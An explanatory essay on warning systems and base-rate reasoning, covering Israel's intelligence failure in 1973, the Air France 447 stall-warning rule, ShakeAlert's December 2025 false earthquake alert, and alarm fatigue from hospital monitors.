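At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Syria sent 1,400 tanks against 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights, and Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal with 1,300 tanks against 450 Israeli soldiers in sixteen small forts. Four-fifths of Israel's army were reservists, who needed at least two days' warning to reach the fronts. Eli Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, did not report that war was coming until about 4:30 that morning, and he expected it to start at 6 p.m.

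*Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an American review that called the earlier evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", although not conclusive. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. Senior officials dismissed this as vague and probably guesswork, according to Brookings. One analyst, Zusia Keniezer, concluded that war with both countries was near, but his superior called him an alarmist.

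The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on a belief known as "the conception". Under this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The belief had a good source in Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of a former Egyptian president, who had sold Egypt's war plans to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He reported that President Anwar Sadat was waiting for long-range bombers and Scud missiles. But his report described what Sadat thought at the time, and the commission found that the conception was obsolete by October 1973.

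Some historians and journalists doubt that the conception explains the surprise. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces that idea to the commission and questions it. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* argues that the belief had already broken down in the spring, after Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt and gave it the means to hit Israel's interior. If so, the officers who dismissed the October build-up may have relied more on the simpler explanation that Egypt often held exercises.

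Zeira defended that explanation. In testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, he argued that an officer who sees troops massing along the canal for the fourth time will take it for a drill. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the CIA's Middle East expert also thought Egypt was holding exercises, as it had in the previous two years, and an American intelligence report concluded on 4 October that war was not expected. This agreement added little evidence, because analysts in both countries relied on the same pattern and Israel had shared its analysis with Washington that spring.

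Three peaceful build-ups are also weak evidence about a fourth. If an event has happened s times in n occasions and nothing else is known, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next time at (s + 1) / (n + 2). After three build-ups without an attack, the rule gives a one in five chance of attack at the fourth. Israeli analysts knew far more and could reasonably have chosen a lower figure, but the run of exercises alone did not justify one. The Agranat Commission also found that the size of the forces in October, and the way they faced the fronts, had no precedent. As at Opana, the innocent explanation was plausible in general but fitted the details badly.

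In the usual account, Israel called up reservists at great expense in May 1973 because Egypt seemed about to attack. When no attack came, the next warning became less credible, and military intelligence, which had thought war unlikely, gained authority. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* disputes part of this, arguing that the reservists were called up for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Whatever the reason for the call-up, any extra confidence in the analysts was misplaced, because someone who always predicted peace would also have been right in May.

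Confidence in the exercise explanation also led Israel to collect less intelligence. The commission criticised Zeira for not using other means of gathering intelligence available to him. He had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way, a promise the commission thought groundless. Commanders relied on this promise so completely that they had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone. They took the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, when it mainly reflected what Zeira already believed.

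Until the last morning, military intelligence rated war a "low probability", and at times even lower than low. A low probability could still have justified mobilising. If calling up some of the reserves cost a hundredth of the damage it might prevent, the alarm threshold would be a 1% chance of war, and many people would call even 5% low. The commission reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, finding that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, to keep the two sides' forces in proportion, and an extensive one by 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

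Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, thought war unlikely, but after Hussein's warning he sent an armoured brigade to the Golan. That doubled the number of tanks there and, in Brookings' judgment, prevented a defeat on that front.

### When an opponent supplies the context

The B-17s arrived on the morning of the Japanese attack by coincidence, but Egypt controlled the exercises that made its preparations look normal. The Agranat Commission concluded that Egypt had used the October exercise as a disguise. It is less clear whether Egypt held the earlier exercises for that purpose, but they helped the deception either way.

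A human opponent who knows an alerting system's rules can change the base rate by timing an attack for when the system is least sensitive. The timing of earthquakes doesn't depend on those rules, so the frequency of past earthquakes remains a usable base rate even if the designers publish every rule.

Suppose a country has a 5% chance of attacking in a given year and holds two two-week exercises a year. If the timing of an attack were unrelated to the exercises, each exercise would have about a 0.2% chance of concealing one. If the country would attack only under cover of an exercise, the chance would be 2.5%, about thirteen times as high. A neighbour that assumed the timing was unrelated would badly underestimate the danger during exercises, which is when the attack would come. Fraudsters who imitate normal customers exploit the same weakness, and an enemy who knew Petrov's reasoning could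 have done so too.

Mobilising against every exercise doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can then hold exercises to exhaust the defender. The defender should instead take precautions it can easily repeat, such as Dayan's brigade, and look for evidence that the opponent would find hard to stage. An exercise is easy to announce, so the announcement should count for little. Hussein's information deserved more weight because much of it came from a Syrian division commander who was secretly working for Jordan and had access to the war plans.

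### A stall warning that stopped during a stall

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. External sensors measure the angle of attack, while forward-facing Pitot tubes measure air pressure, which computers use to calculate airspeed.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings suddenly dropped. According to the final report of the BEA (2012), France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot tubes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed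 and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

Air France 447's computers correctly treated the airspeed readings as suspect. They normally use the middle of three readings and reject any that differs too much from the other two, which protects against one blocked pitot tube but not against ice in all three. They also check separately for a drop of more than 30 knots within a second, which suggests that several tubes have failed together. But the screens showed the crew only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and no message that the airspeed was unreliable.

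The stall warning could not sound if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack values as invalid. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid measurement, and the designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings. The computers were therefore using airspeed as context to judge whether the angle-of-attack readings were valid.

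The rule failed because a severe stall can produce a very low airspeed reading. The aircraft was falling with its nose up, and air was hitting it from below at an angle of more than 40 degrees, so the forward-facing tubes measured much less than its true speed. The last recorded values were 107 knots over the ground and a descent of 10,912 feet per minute, which give a total speed of roughly 150 knots.

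The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds when the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the warning returned, correctly, because the aircraft was still deep in the stall. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which made the stall worse and stopped the warning. It would have seemed to anyone in the cockpit that lowering the nose, which was the right action, caused the stall and that raising it ended the stall.

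The rule was probably not the main cause of the crash. The pilots had not responded to the 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned and the warning became intermittent. But the rule, which was meant to prevent spurious warnings, may also have done harm earlier. When the airspeed readings first collapsed, the warning sounded only briefly, although the pilot's inputs should have kept it going for several seconds. The BEA attributed this to some of the readings falling below 60 knots, and thought the brief warnings might have led the crew to doubt the long one that followed.

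The pilots were also interpreting the warning in context. The BEA suggests that the noise of the air and the shaking may have led the pilot at the controls to think the aircraft was flying too fast. On an A330 this kind of shaking occurs only near a stall, so he may have taken a sign of a stall as a reason to doubt the warning. He may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only while the automatic protection is working. None of this is certain, because neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and they may not have recognised it after a different alert had been sounding for so long.

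The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. A better rule could have used the altitude, which the computers already had. An aircraft measuring less than 60 knots is normally on a runway, but at 35,000 feet the same reading means either that the pitot tubes are blocked, in which case the angle-of-attack sensors may still be working properly, or that the aircraft is in serious trouble.

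In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter and solely culpable for the crash of Air France 447 (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

Boeing's 737 MAX had the opposite fault. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors without checking the other. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and stay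 inactive if they disagree. The software can't determine which sensor is wrong from the disagreement alone, but staying inactive is a reasonable default when an unneeded dive is much more dangerous than a flight without MCAS. The risks were different for the A330's stall warning, because a spurious warning in cruise is usually less dangerous than silence during a real stall.

### Explanations that fit every reading

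At Pearl Harbor, Tyler thought even the bombing was Navy practice until somebody under attack phoned him. Brookings describes how Israeli officials in 1973 fitted every sign of war into their existing concept and then explained it away. On Air France 447, the A330's computers would have rejected any angle-of-attack reading below 60 knots, however extreme. In all three cases, no sensor reading could have overturned the fixed explanation or rule.

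The 60-knot rule declared the readings invalid, which in effect gave them a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they were not evidence either way. An explanation that fits every observation does the same. If "it's an exercise" can account for any number of tanks in any position, no number of tanks counts as evidence of war. Analysts can guard against this by deciding in advance what they would not expect to see in an exercise.

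Dismissing warnings one at a time causes a similar problem. Suppose war has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and five independent warnings arrive, each three times as likely before a war as during an exercise. Together they multiply the odds by 243, raising the probability of war to about 20%. An analyst who dismisses each warning and returns to the original prior before considering the next will never estimate the probability above 0.3%. Many of the warnings in 1973 described the same build-up and were not independent, so the true multiplier would have been smaller. But Hussein's report and Israel's own observations of the troops came from different sources, so each should have made the other harder to dismiss.

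## Earthquake alerts in California and Nevada

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs in California, Oregon and Washington, has a few seconds to determine whether an earthquake has begun and how large it is. Israel's analysts had days to weigh the evidence in 1973, and the crew of Air France 447 had minutes. Nobody checks ShakeAlert's result before phones sound, so any context it uses must already be in the software.

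### From the first waves to a phone alert

An earthquake sends out P-waves, which travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and carry most of the destructive energy. A warning system estimates the earthquake's size and position from the P-waves at the nearest stations, then tries to reach people before the S-waves do. *Bayes' theorem and linear discriminant analysis applied to seismic early warning*, a chapter of the same California Institute of Technology thesis that derived the alarm threshold, sets out the time available:

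warning time = S-wave arrival − time to make the estimate − time to send it

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues) describes the software that went live in March 2024. An algorithm called EPIC makes the first estimate once P-waves have reached at least four stations. Where stations are dense, that takes four to six seconds from the start of the earthquake, and many phones receive the alert within another five. S-waves take about 20 seconds to reach someone 70 kilometres away, who therefore gets around ten seconds of warning. A ten-second human review would use up all of that time, and people need five to fifteen seconds to drop to the floor, get under cover and hold on. USGS has staff on watch around the clock, but they check the data after the alert has gone out, as ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in Fox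 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

Estimates made this quickly are often wrong. EPIC gives most weight to the stations with the longest recordings, which may be only one or two of the first four. This helps it track an earthquake that is still growing, but one station with unusually strong waves can make the estimate too high. In tests, the highest magnitude that ShakeAlert reported during an earthquake tended to be too high. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake near El Centro in February 2024 was first estimated at 5.8, which means ten times the wave amplitude.

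ShakeAlert deals with this partly through a rule called the Alert Pause, which limits alerts to within 100 kilometres of the epicentre for the first five seconds. When an earthquake struck Prattville in northern California in May 2023, the magnitude estimate fell from 6.4 to 5.5 during the pause, so Sacramento did not receive an unnecessary alert. ShakeAlert still uses the early estimate to alert people near the epicentre, because a better one would reach them too late.

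### Five stations, three faults

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones as far away as San Francisco warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, that had not happened. According to Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley quoted in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), it was the first alert the system had sent by mistake since public alerts began in October 2019.

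USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Five seismometers near the state border had reported shaking. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres were malfunctioning. The fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. A month earlier, Christie Rowe, the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had blamed a faulty power system at one station, which Lux said had disrupted data transmission. The two accounts are consistent if the power fault caused the communications fault, but USGS does not say that it did.

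Simultaneous reports of shaking from five stations can be strong evidence of an earthquake if the stations err independently. Suppose each station detects 99% of nearby earthquakes and triggers falsely in 1% of minutes, which gives each trigger a likelihood ratio of about 100. Suppose also that an earthquake this large strikes the area once in 10 million minutes, or about every 19 years. Five independent triggers then have a combined ratio of about 10 billion, which raises the odds of an earthquake from 1 to 10 million to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. But three stations that always fail together have a combined ratio of only about 100, compared with a million for three independent stations.

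| How three of the five stations fail | Combined likelihood ratio | How often all five trigger falsely | Chance the earthquake is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 billion | once in 19,000 years | 99.9% |
| One false trigger in ten comes from a fault that trips all three | 10 million | once in 19 years | about 50% |
| Every false trigger comes from a fault that trips all three | 1 million | once in 2 years | about 9% |

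These figures are invented. In the middle row, only a tenth of each station's false triggers are shared, yet the probability drops from near certainty to about one half.

The communications fault alone could not have caused the alert, because EPIC needs four stations and the fault affected three. The other two errors may have been less of a coincidence than they seem. USGS calls noise triggers common at city stations, though they are rarely strong enough to matter, and a broken seismometer can keep producing false readings until somebody repairs it or takes it offline.

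One possible remedy is to count communications routes as well as stations, and to require reports from at least two routes. But a real earthquake in an area with few sensors might take longer to meet that requirement. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 39 miles east of Carson City on 9 December 2024, the first message took 16.3 seconds, according to ShakeAlert (2024), and its magnitude estimate was exactly right. Any further delay would have added to a wait that was already three or four times the usual one. The earthquake also shows that a magnitude 5.9 near Carson City was plausible, so knowledge of the region could not have ruled out the false alert for one a year later.

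ShakeAlert's other algorithms offered little corroboration here. FinDer, which estimates the length and direction of the rupture, uses the same seismic network, so bad data can distort its results too. Another algorithm uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, and its data travel by largely separate routes. But it starts only after the seismic algorithms have detected an earthquake. It contributes a magnitude only if their estimate is at least 6.0 and its own is at least 7.0, so it contributed nothing for the supposed magnitude 5.9 earthquake.

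Lux said the software should have discarded the bad data. USGS agreed that its safeguards had been insufficient and said in January 2026 that it was changing how the software recognises and handles false triggers. Meanwhile, operators had temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, a sensible precaution that also meant losing those stations' data on any real earthquake. In a letter dated 10 December, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025) asked whether USGS was considering further verification before public alerts. Any such check has to run in software within the few seconds available.

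False triggers were a problem before the December alert. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that during the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, a false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, accurate. The paper still lists the handling of such triggers as something to improve, even though this one had helped by chance. In March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, according to SFist's *Another technical glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out* (2026). They were listed at magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, too small to set off phone alarms.

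### What silent stations add

A station that has not reported shaking also provides evidence. If one station triggers and a working station 20 kilometres away has not triggered a second later, either the first trigger was false or the earthquake is somewhere from which the waves have not yet reached the second station. The longer the second station goes without triggering, the fewer such places remain. P-waves cover 20 kilometres in a little over three seconds, so after that none are left, and a false trigger becomes the main remaining explanation.

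With the invented figures above, a working station misses 1% of nearby earthquakes and stays quiet in 99% of ordinary minutes. Its silence therefore divides the odds of an earthquake by about 100. In the bottom row of the table, one silent neighbouring station would cut the chance of an earthquake from 9% to about 0.1%.

This assumes that the neighbour is working. If there is a one in ten chance that it has failed without anyone noticing, its silence divides the odds of an earthquake by only about nine. Two silent stations that depend on the same broken link count as one, for the same reason that three triggers can. Likewise, in the missile alarms, a radar that detected nothing was evidence against an attack only if it was working.

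Station failures are common enough to matter. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, reports that about 30% of the stations Cal OES funds or operates with its partners need some maintenance each month, from software updates to replacing cut cables. The thesis's final chapter, *Conclusions*, suggests that silence can also reveal faults. If one station triggers and its neighbour does not respond by the time the waves should have reached it, the neighbour may be out of order. But the first station may instead have triggered falsely, so the software needs more stations or a recent health report to tell which. The chapter also proposes treating a station as possibly faulty if its magnitude estimate is more than two units from the average of the others. In December 2025 this check could have caught one wild reading, but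 three stations with similar errors would have pulled the average towards their own estimates.

USGS's explanation covers the five stations that reported shaking but does not give the number of working stations nearby that reported no shaking. Without that number, it is hard to judge how much contrary evidence the software had when it sent the alert.

### Putting context into the formula

Georgia Cua, who wrote the thesis, developed a method called the Virtual Seismologist to imitate what an expert does with the first scraps of data. A seismologist looking at a few seconds of recording also knows where the faults are, which areas have been active lately and which stations are unreliable. Cua put this knowledge into the prior of Bayes' rule, while the recorded waves supplied the evidence:

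P(magnitude, location | readings) ∝ P(readings | magnitude, location) × P(magnitude, location)

The prior also includes the Gutenberg-Richter law, which describes how much more common small earthquakes are than large ones. In most regions, earthquakes are about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A system that leaves out the law still has a prior, because it assumes that magnitude 7 earthquakes are as common as magnitude 3 earthquakes. Cua pointed out that this assumption is certainly false.

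The law lowers the estimate most when the data are poor. Suppose the readings alone point to magnitude m, with an error that follows a bell curve of standard deviation σ. With the law included, the most probable magnitude becomes

M = m − 2.3σ²

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. If σ is 0.5, the law takes off nearly 0.6 of a magnitude. By the time more stations have reduced σ to 0.2, it takes off less than 0.1. An early reading of 5.4 would fall to about 4.8, below the magnitude of 5.0 at which ShakeAlert sends alerts through the national wireless emergency system.

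This correction is right on average, because small earthquakes are so common that most earthquakes that look like a 5.4 on poor data are actually smaller. But when the earthquake really is a 5.4, the correction makes the estimate too low and may prevent a warning that people needed.

Cua compared estimates with and without the law on recordings of four California earthquakes: Hector Mine (magnitude 7.1), San Simeon (6.5), Parkfield (6.0) and Yorba Linda (4.75). *How to use early warning information* reports that estimates with the law began below the true magnitude in all four. Without it, the estimate was too high only at Parkfield, where the fault was breaking towards the main station and so sent it unusually strong waves. The law brought that estimate back below 6.0, which removed the only error of the kind that causes false alarms, but it also made every early estimate too low.

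Part of the underestimate came from the readings. In a large earthquake, the strongest P-waves have usually not arrived after three seconds, so the first estimate tends to be low even without the law. The formula above assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. When the readings are already biased low, a prior that is correct for earthquakes in general makes the estimate worse for large ones. It would be better to model how P-waves build up during a large earthquake than to use a prior that overstates how common large earthquakes are.

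Four earthquakes are also a poor test of the trade-off. All of them were strong enough to attract study, so they mostly show the law's disadvantage. Its benefit would appear in small earthquakes, which are far more common and which a system might mistake for dangerous ones. Cua acknowledged that she needed results from many more earthquakes, particularly to learn how much estimates made with the law usually rise and how often estimates made without it are too high.

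Without those results, she could say what a user should do in only one case. If the chance of damaging shaking is above the user's alarm threshold even with the law included, the user should act, because the estimate will probably rise further. If only the estimate without the law is above the threshold, it is unclear which estimate to follow. If both are below it, the user might still have reason to act, because the estimate with the law always rose in her examples and might soon cross the threshold.

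### Foreshocks at Hector Mine

The 1999 Hector Mine earthquake struck a part of the Mojave Desert with few seismic stations. When only one station has detected P-waves, their amplitude alone is a poor guide to the earthquake's size or distance, because a small earthquake nearby can produce the same amplitude as a large one far away. Where stations are this far apart, assuming that the earthquake is at the first station to detect it can misplace it by about a hundred kilometres.

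The context here was unusually good because 18 small shocks had occurred in the previous 24 hours within a kilometre of where the large one began. Three seconds after the first detection, with data from one station, the Virtual Seismologist placed the epicentre within two kilometres of its true position and estimated the magnitude at 6.2. After another 2.5 seconds, when P-waves had still reached only that station, it raised its magnitude estimate to 7.2.

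Recent shocks can also make location estimates less accurate. Before the San Simeon and Parkfield earthquakes, small, unrelated shocks had occurred in the area around the first station to trigger, and these skewed the first estimates. The error could not extend beyond that area, because an earthquake elsewhere would have reached a different station first. Other stations still had not triggered, and within three seconds this information had brought the estimates to within 7 kilometres of the true epicentre at San Simeon and 1 kilometre at Parkfield.

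Earthquakes more often follow unrelated shocks or none at all. *Conclusions* cites two surveys of California-area earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, in which 35% and 44% had foreshocks. A prior based on recent shocks would therefore miss the right place more than half the time. It is still worth having, because the mistakes are small and last only seconds. Sensor readings can also override it, which the A330's 60-knot rule does not allow.

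### Who should apply the prior?

Cua and her adviser debated whether a network should broadcast the single most probable estimate. They concluded that the Gutenberg-Richter law had to be applied at some point, but that the user might apply it instead of the network. Users might include the law if false alarms would cause them serious problems, and could ignore it otherwise.

She therefore proposed that the network send users the sensor evidence separately from the prior. Users would download the prior in advance, perhaps once a day, including short-term earthquake forecasts and reports on which stations were working. When an earthquake struck, their own software would combine the two and choose an estimate with or without the law, depending on the consequences of a false alarm and a miss. Sending the sensor evidence alone could also take much less data, because a few bell curves can usually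 describe it, while the combined result can have an irregular shape.

This arrangement makes it harder to count the same context twice, because users know that the prior is not already in the signal. But users must keep their software up to date and understand what leaving out the law implies, and Cua accepted that the network would have to teach them. A daily download might also be too slow. The shocks that helped so much at Hector Mine all happened within 24 hours of the main earthquake, and some could easily have come after the last update.

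Switching the law on and off is also an indirect way to account for the harm from false and missed alarms. A user with a full set of probabilities could keep the law and set a lower alarm threshold instead. Choosing between estimates made with and without the law makes most sense when a network sends only its best guess, or when nobody trusts the model of the early readings.

### What working systems do

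When engineers turned the Virtual Seismologist into real-time software, they removed most of its context. Behr, Clinton and colleagues (2014), in *On the use of prior information in the Virtual Seismologist real-time implementations*, explain that both working versions took their locations from standard, well-tested programs. The locations were stable, but this left the method only the magnitude to estimate. Because it treated all magnitudes as equally likely beforehand, the estimate was "effectively" based on the readings alone. The standard programs also needed P-waves at four stations, which delayed the warning considerably. These versions could not have produced the Hector Mine result, which came from one station and a cluster of foreshocks. Behr and colleagues were replaying more than 400 Swiss events, including 20 false detections, to test how much the missing information could help.

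The Virtual Seismologist was one of three algorithms in the ShakeAlert prototype, but version 3 does not include it. It still runs alongside FinDer in other countries' systems, including Costa Rica's, according to Massin (2024). In the United States, context has been returning mainly in how earthquakes are located. EPIC has trouble with earthquakes outside the network, where all the stations lie on one side, and Williamson, Lux and Allen (2023), in *Improving Out of Network Earthquake Locations Using Prior Seismicity*, proposed using past earthquakes as a prior. They later compared EPIC with and without the prior on the 2024 Cape Mendocino sequence, in *Performance of bEPIC Through the 2024 M 7.0 Mendocino Earthquake Sequence*, and *Shakealert Earthquake Early Warning* lists EPIC with Bayesian priors among the changes put through ShakeAlert's test platform. Cal OES attributes about 70% of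 false and missed alerts to earthquakes around the Mendocino Triple Junction, where three tectonic plates meet.

A location prior is less risky than the Gutenberg-Richter law because it mainly affects where the alert goes. Neither would have helped much against the false alert in December 2025, because they only help estimate an earthquake's location or size once one is assumed to have happened. Lowering the false magnitude 5.9 estimate by half a unit would have shrunk the area that received the alert, but 5.4 was still high enough to send it.

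Research by Lucy Yin and Thomas Heaton comes closer to the question of whether the ground shook at all. In *Making Earthquake Early Warning Faster and More Accurate Using ETAS Seismicity Models*, Yin, Meier and Heaton (2017) proposed using a statistical model of aftershocks as the prior for an earthquake's location. A ShakeAlert summary of the work describes an attempt to use the same model to distinguish earthquakes from noise, because real signals are more common during an active period. This should speed up warnings of aftershocks, but a system that required stronger evidence in quiet areas would be slowest to warn of earthquakes without foreshocks, which made up more than half of the larger earthquakes in the foreshock surveys. Requiring less evidence in active areas, while leaving the threshold unchanged elsewhere, would avoid this delay but cause more false alarms.

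When ShakeAlert gets an earthquake's magnitude wrong, it still tends to alert too many people. On 24 June 2026, a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, set off phone alerts in Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the first estimate was too high. Reno is well outside the 100-kilometre limit, so if the Alert Pause was working as designed, the estimate must have stayed too high for at least five seconds. Rowe told Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. The threshold rule supports her preference for somebody who loses only a few seconds under a table. It gives less support to an automatic shutdown on the same signal, and McGuire and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand well how repeated unnecessary alerts affect people's response to earthquake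 warnings.

Rowe's laboratory and USGS are planning to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada and will ask Congress for money to build it in the 2028 fiscal year, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). More stations would shorten the wait for a fourth reading. They would also leave more working stations near a faulty one, and if those detected no shaking, they could expose its reading as false. However, if the new stations all send their data through the same link in Reno, one malfunction there could produce matching false readings from many more than three stations.

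## Hospital alarms: heart monitors and sepsis alerts

Earthquake researchers still know little about how repeated unnecessary alerts change people's behaviour. Hospitals have studied the problem since at least the 1990s, because nurses in intensive care hear alarms throughout every shift, most of which require no response. Staff may get so used to needless alarms that they react late to an urgent one or miss it, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

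For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Brushing one's teeth can set off an alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm, and nurses with research training judged 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined to be false.

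### False alarms and unimportant ones

An alarm can be correct and still need no response. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can lead to cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for it, but 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the actionable share of intensive-care alarms below 23%. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. These figures conflict less than they seem to. The San Francisco nurses judged only heart-rhythm alarms, which movement and loose electrodes easily trigger.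 A count of all alarms also includes those set off when blood oxygen dips below its limit for a few seconds, which are valid but need no action.

A second sensor can expose a false alarm, but it would only confirm a true alarm about something unimportant. To reduce unimportant alarms, staff can change the limits for a particular patient, or the monitor can sound only if the problem lasts. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites a project in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. But in another study the paper reviewed, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms.

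### How much do needless alarms delay staff?

People in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, or to respond to them more slowly, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 alarm-related injuries, including 80 deaths, between January 2009 and June 2012, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. In a case newspapers covered in 2010, a monitor signalled a low heart rate several times before a patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit recalled hearing it.

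*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who died after staff turned the alarms off following surgery and did not turn them back on. Such cases show that missed alarms can kill, but they don't show how often false alarms were the reason, since the same thing could happen on a ward with few alarms. The paper also cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how long responses were delayed.

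In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) used 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals to measure how the number of alarms affects response times. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. At the rates they measured, a hundred extra alarms an hour would delay the typical response by about 0.8 seconds for a high-severity alarm and about 21 seconds for a low-severity one.

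Staff therefore seem to keep responding to alarms that the monitor marks as urgent. But a median can hide a few alarms that everybody missed, and staff may confirm an alarm without examining the patient. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that it is unknown how strongly the number of alarms is linked to alarm fatigue, and that researchers have not agreed how to measure the fatigue. This uncertainty matters for any system that silences alarms, because part of its benefit depends on staff responding better to the alarms that remain.

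### Checking the heartbeat against the pulse

A heart monitor records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and displays it as a trace called an electrocardiogram, or ECG. A loose electrode or a moving arm can make the trace look like a dangerous rhythm. Many patients also have a finger clip that uses light to follow the pulse, and some have a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure. If the ECG appears to show that the heart has stopped while the arterial pressure still rises and falls with each beat, the ECG is almost certainly wrong.

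This is corroboration, and it works for the same reason as combining satellites with radar in missile warning, because the sensors have largely different causes of error. A loose electrode, for example, doesn't change the pressure in an artery. The sensors still share some causes of error, since a patient who moves may disturb both the electrodes and the finger clip.

In 2015 PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, ran a contest to see how well programs could use these signals. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms for life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. The 38 competing teams could study 750 of them, and the organisers kept 500 for the test. For each alarm, a program received two ECG signals and at least one pulse or blood pressure signal from the preceding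 five minutes, and had to decide whether the alarm was real. Its score was

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms it kept, TN the false ones it suppressed, FP the false ones it kept and FN the true ones it suppressed. Suppressing a true alarm therefore counted five times as heavily as accepting a false one. Under the threshold rule, that ratio means an alarm should sound if it has more than about a one in six chance of being real.

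A five-to-one penalty looks far too low for a stopped heart, because a wasted trip to the bedside does far less harm than a death. It may be more reasonable for ventricular tachycardia, if most true episodes end before anyone could treat them. The contest used a single penalty for all five rhythms, which could not reflect this difference.

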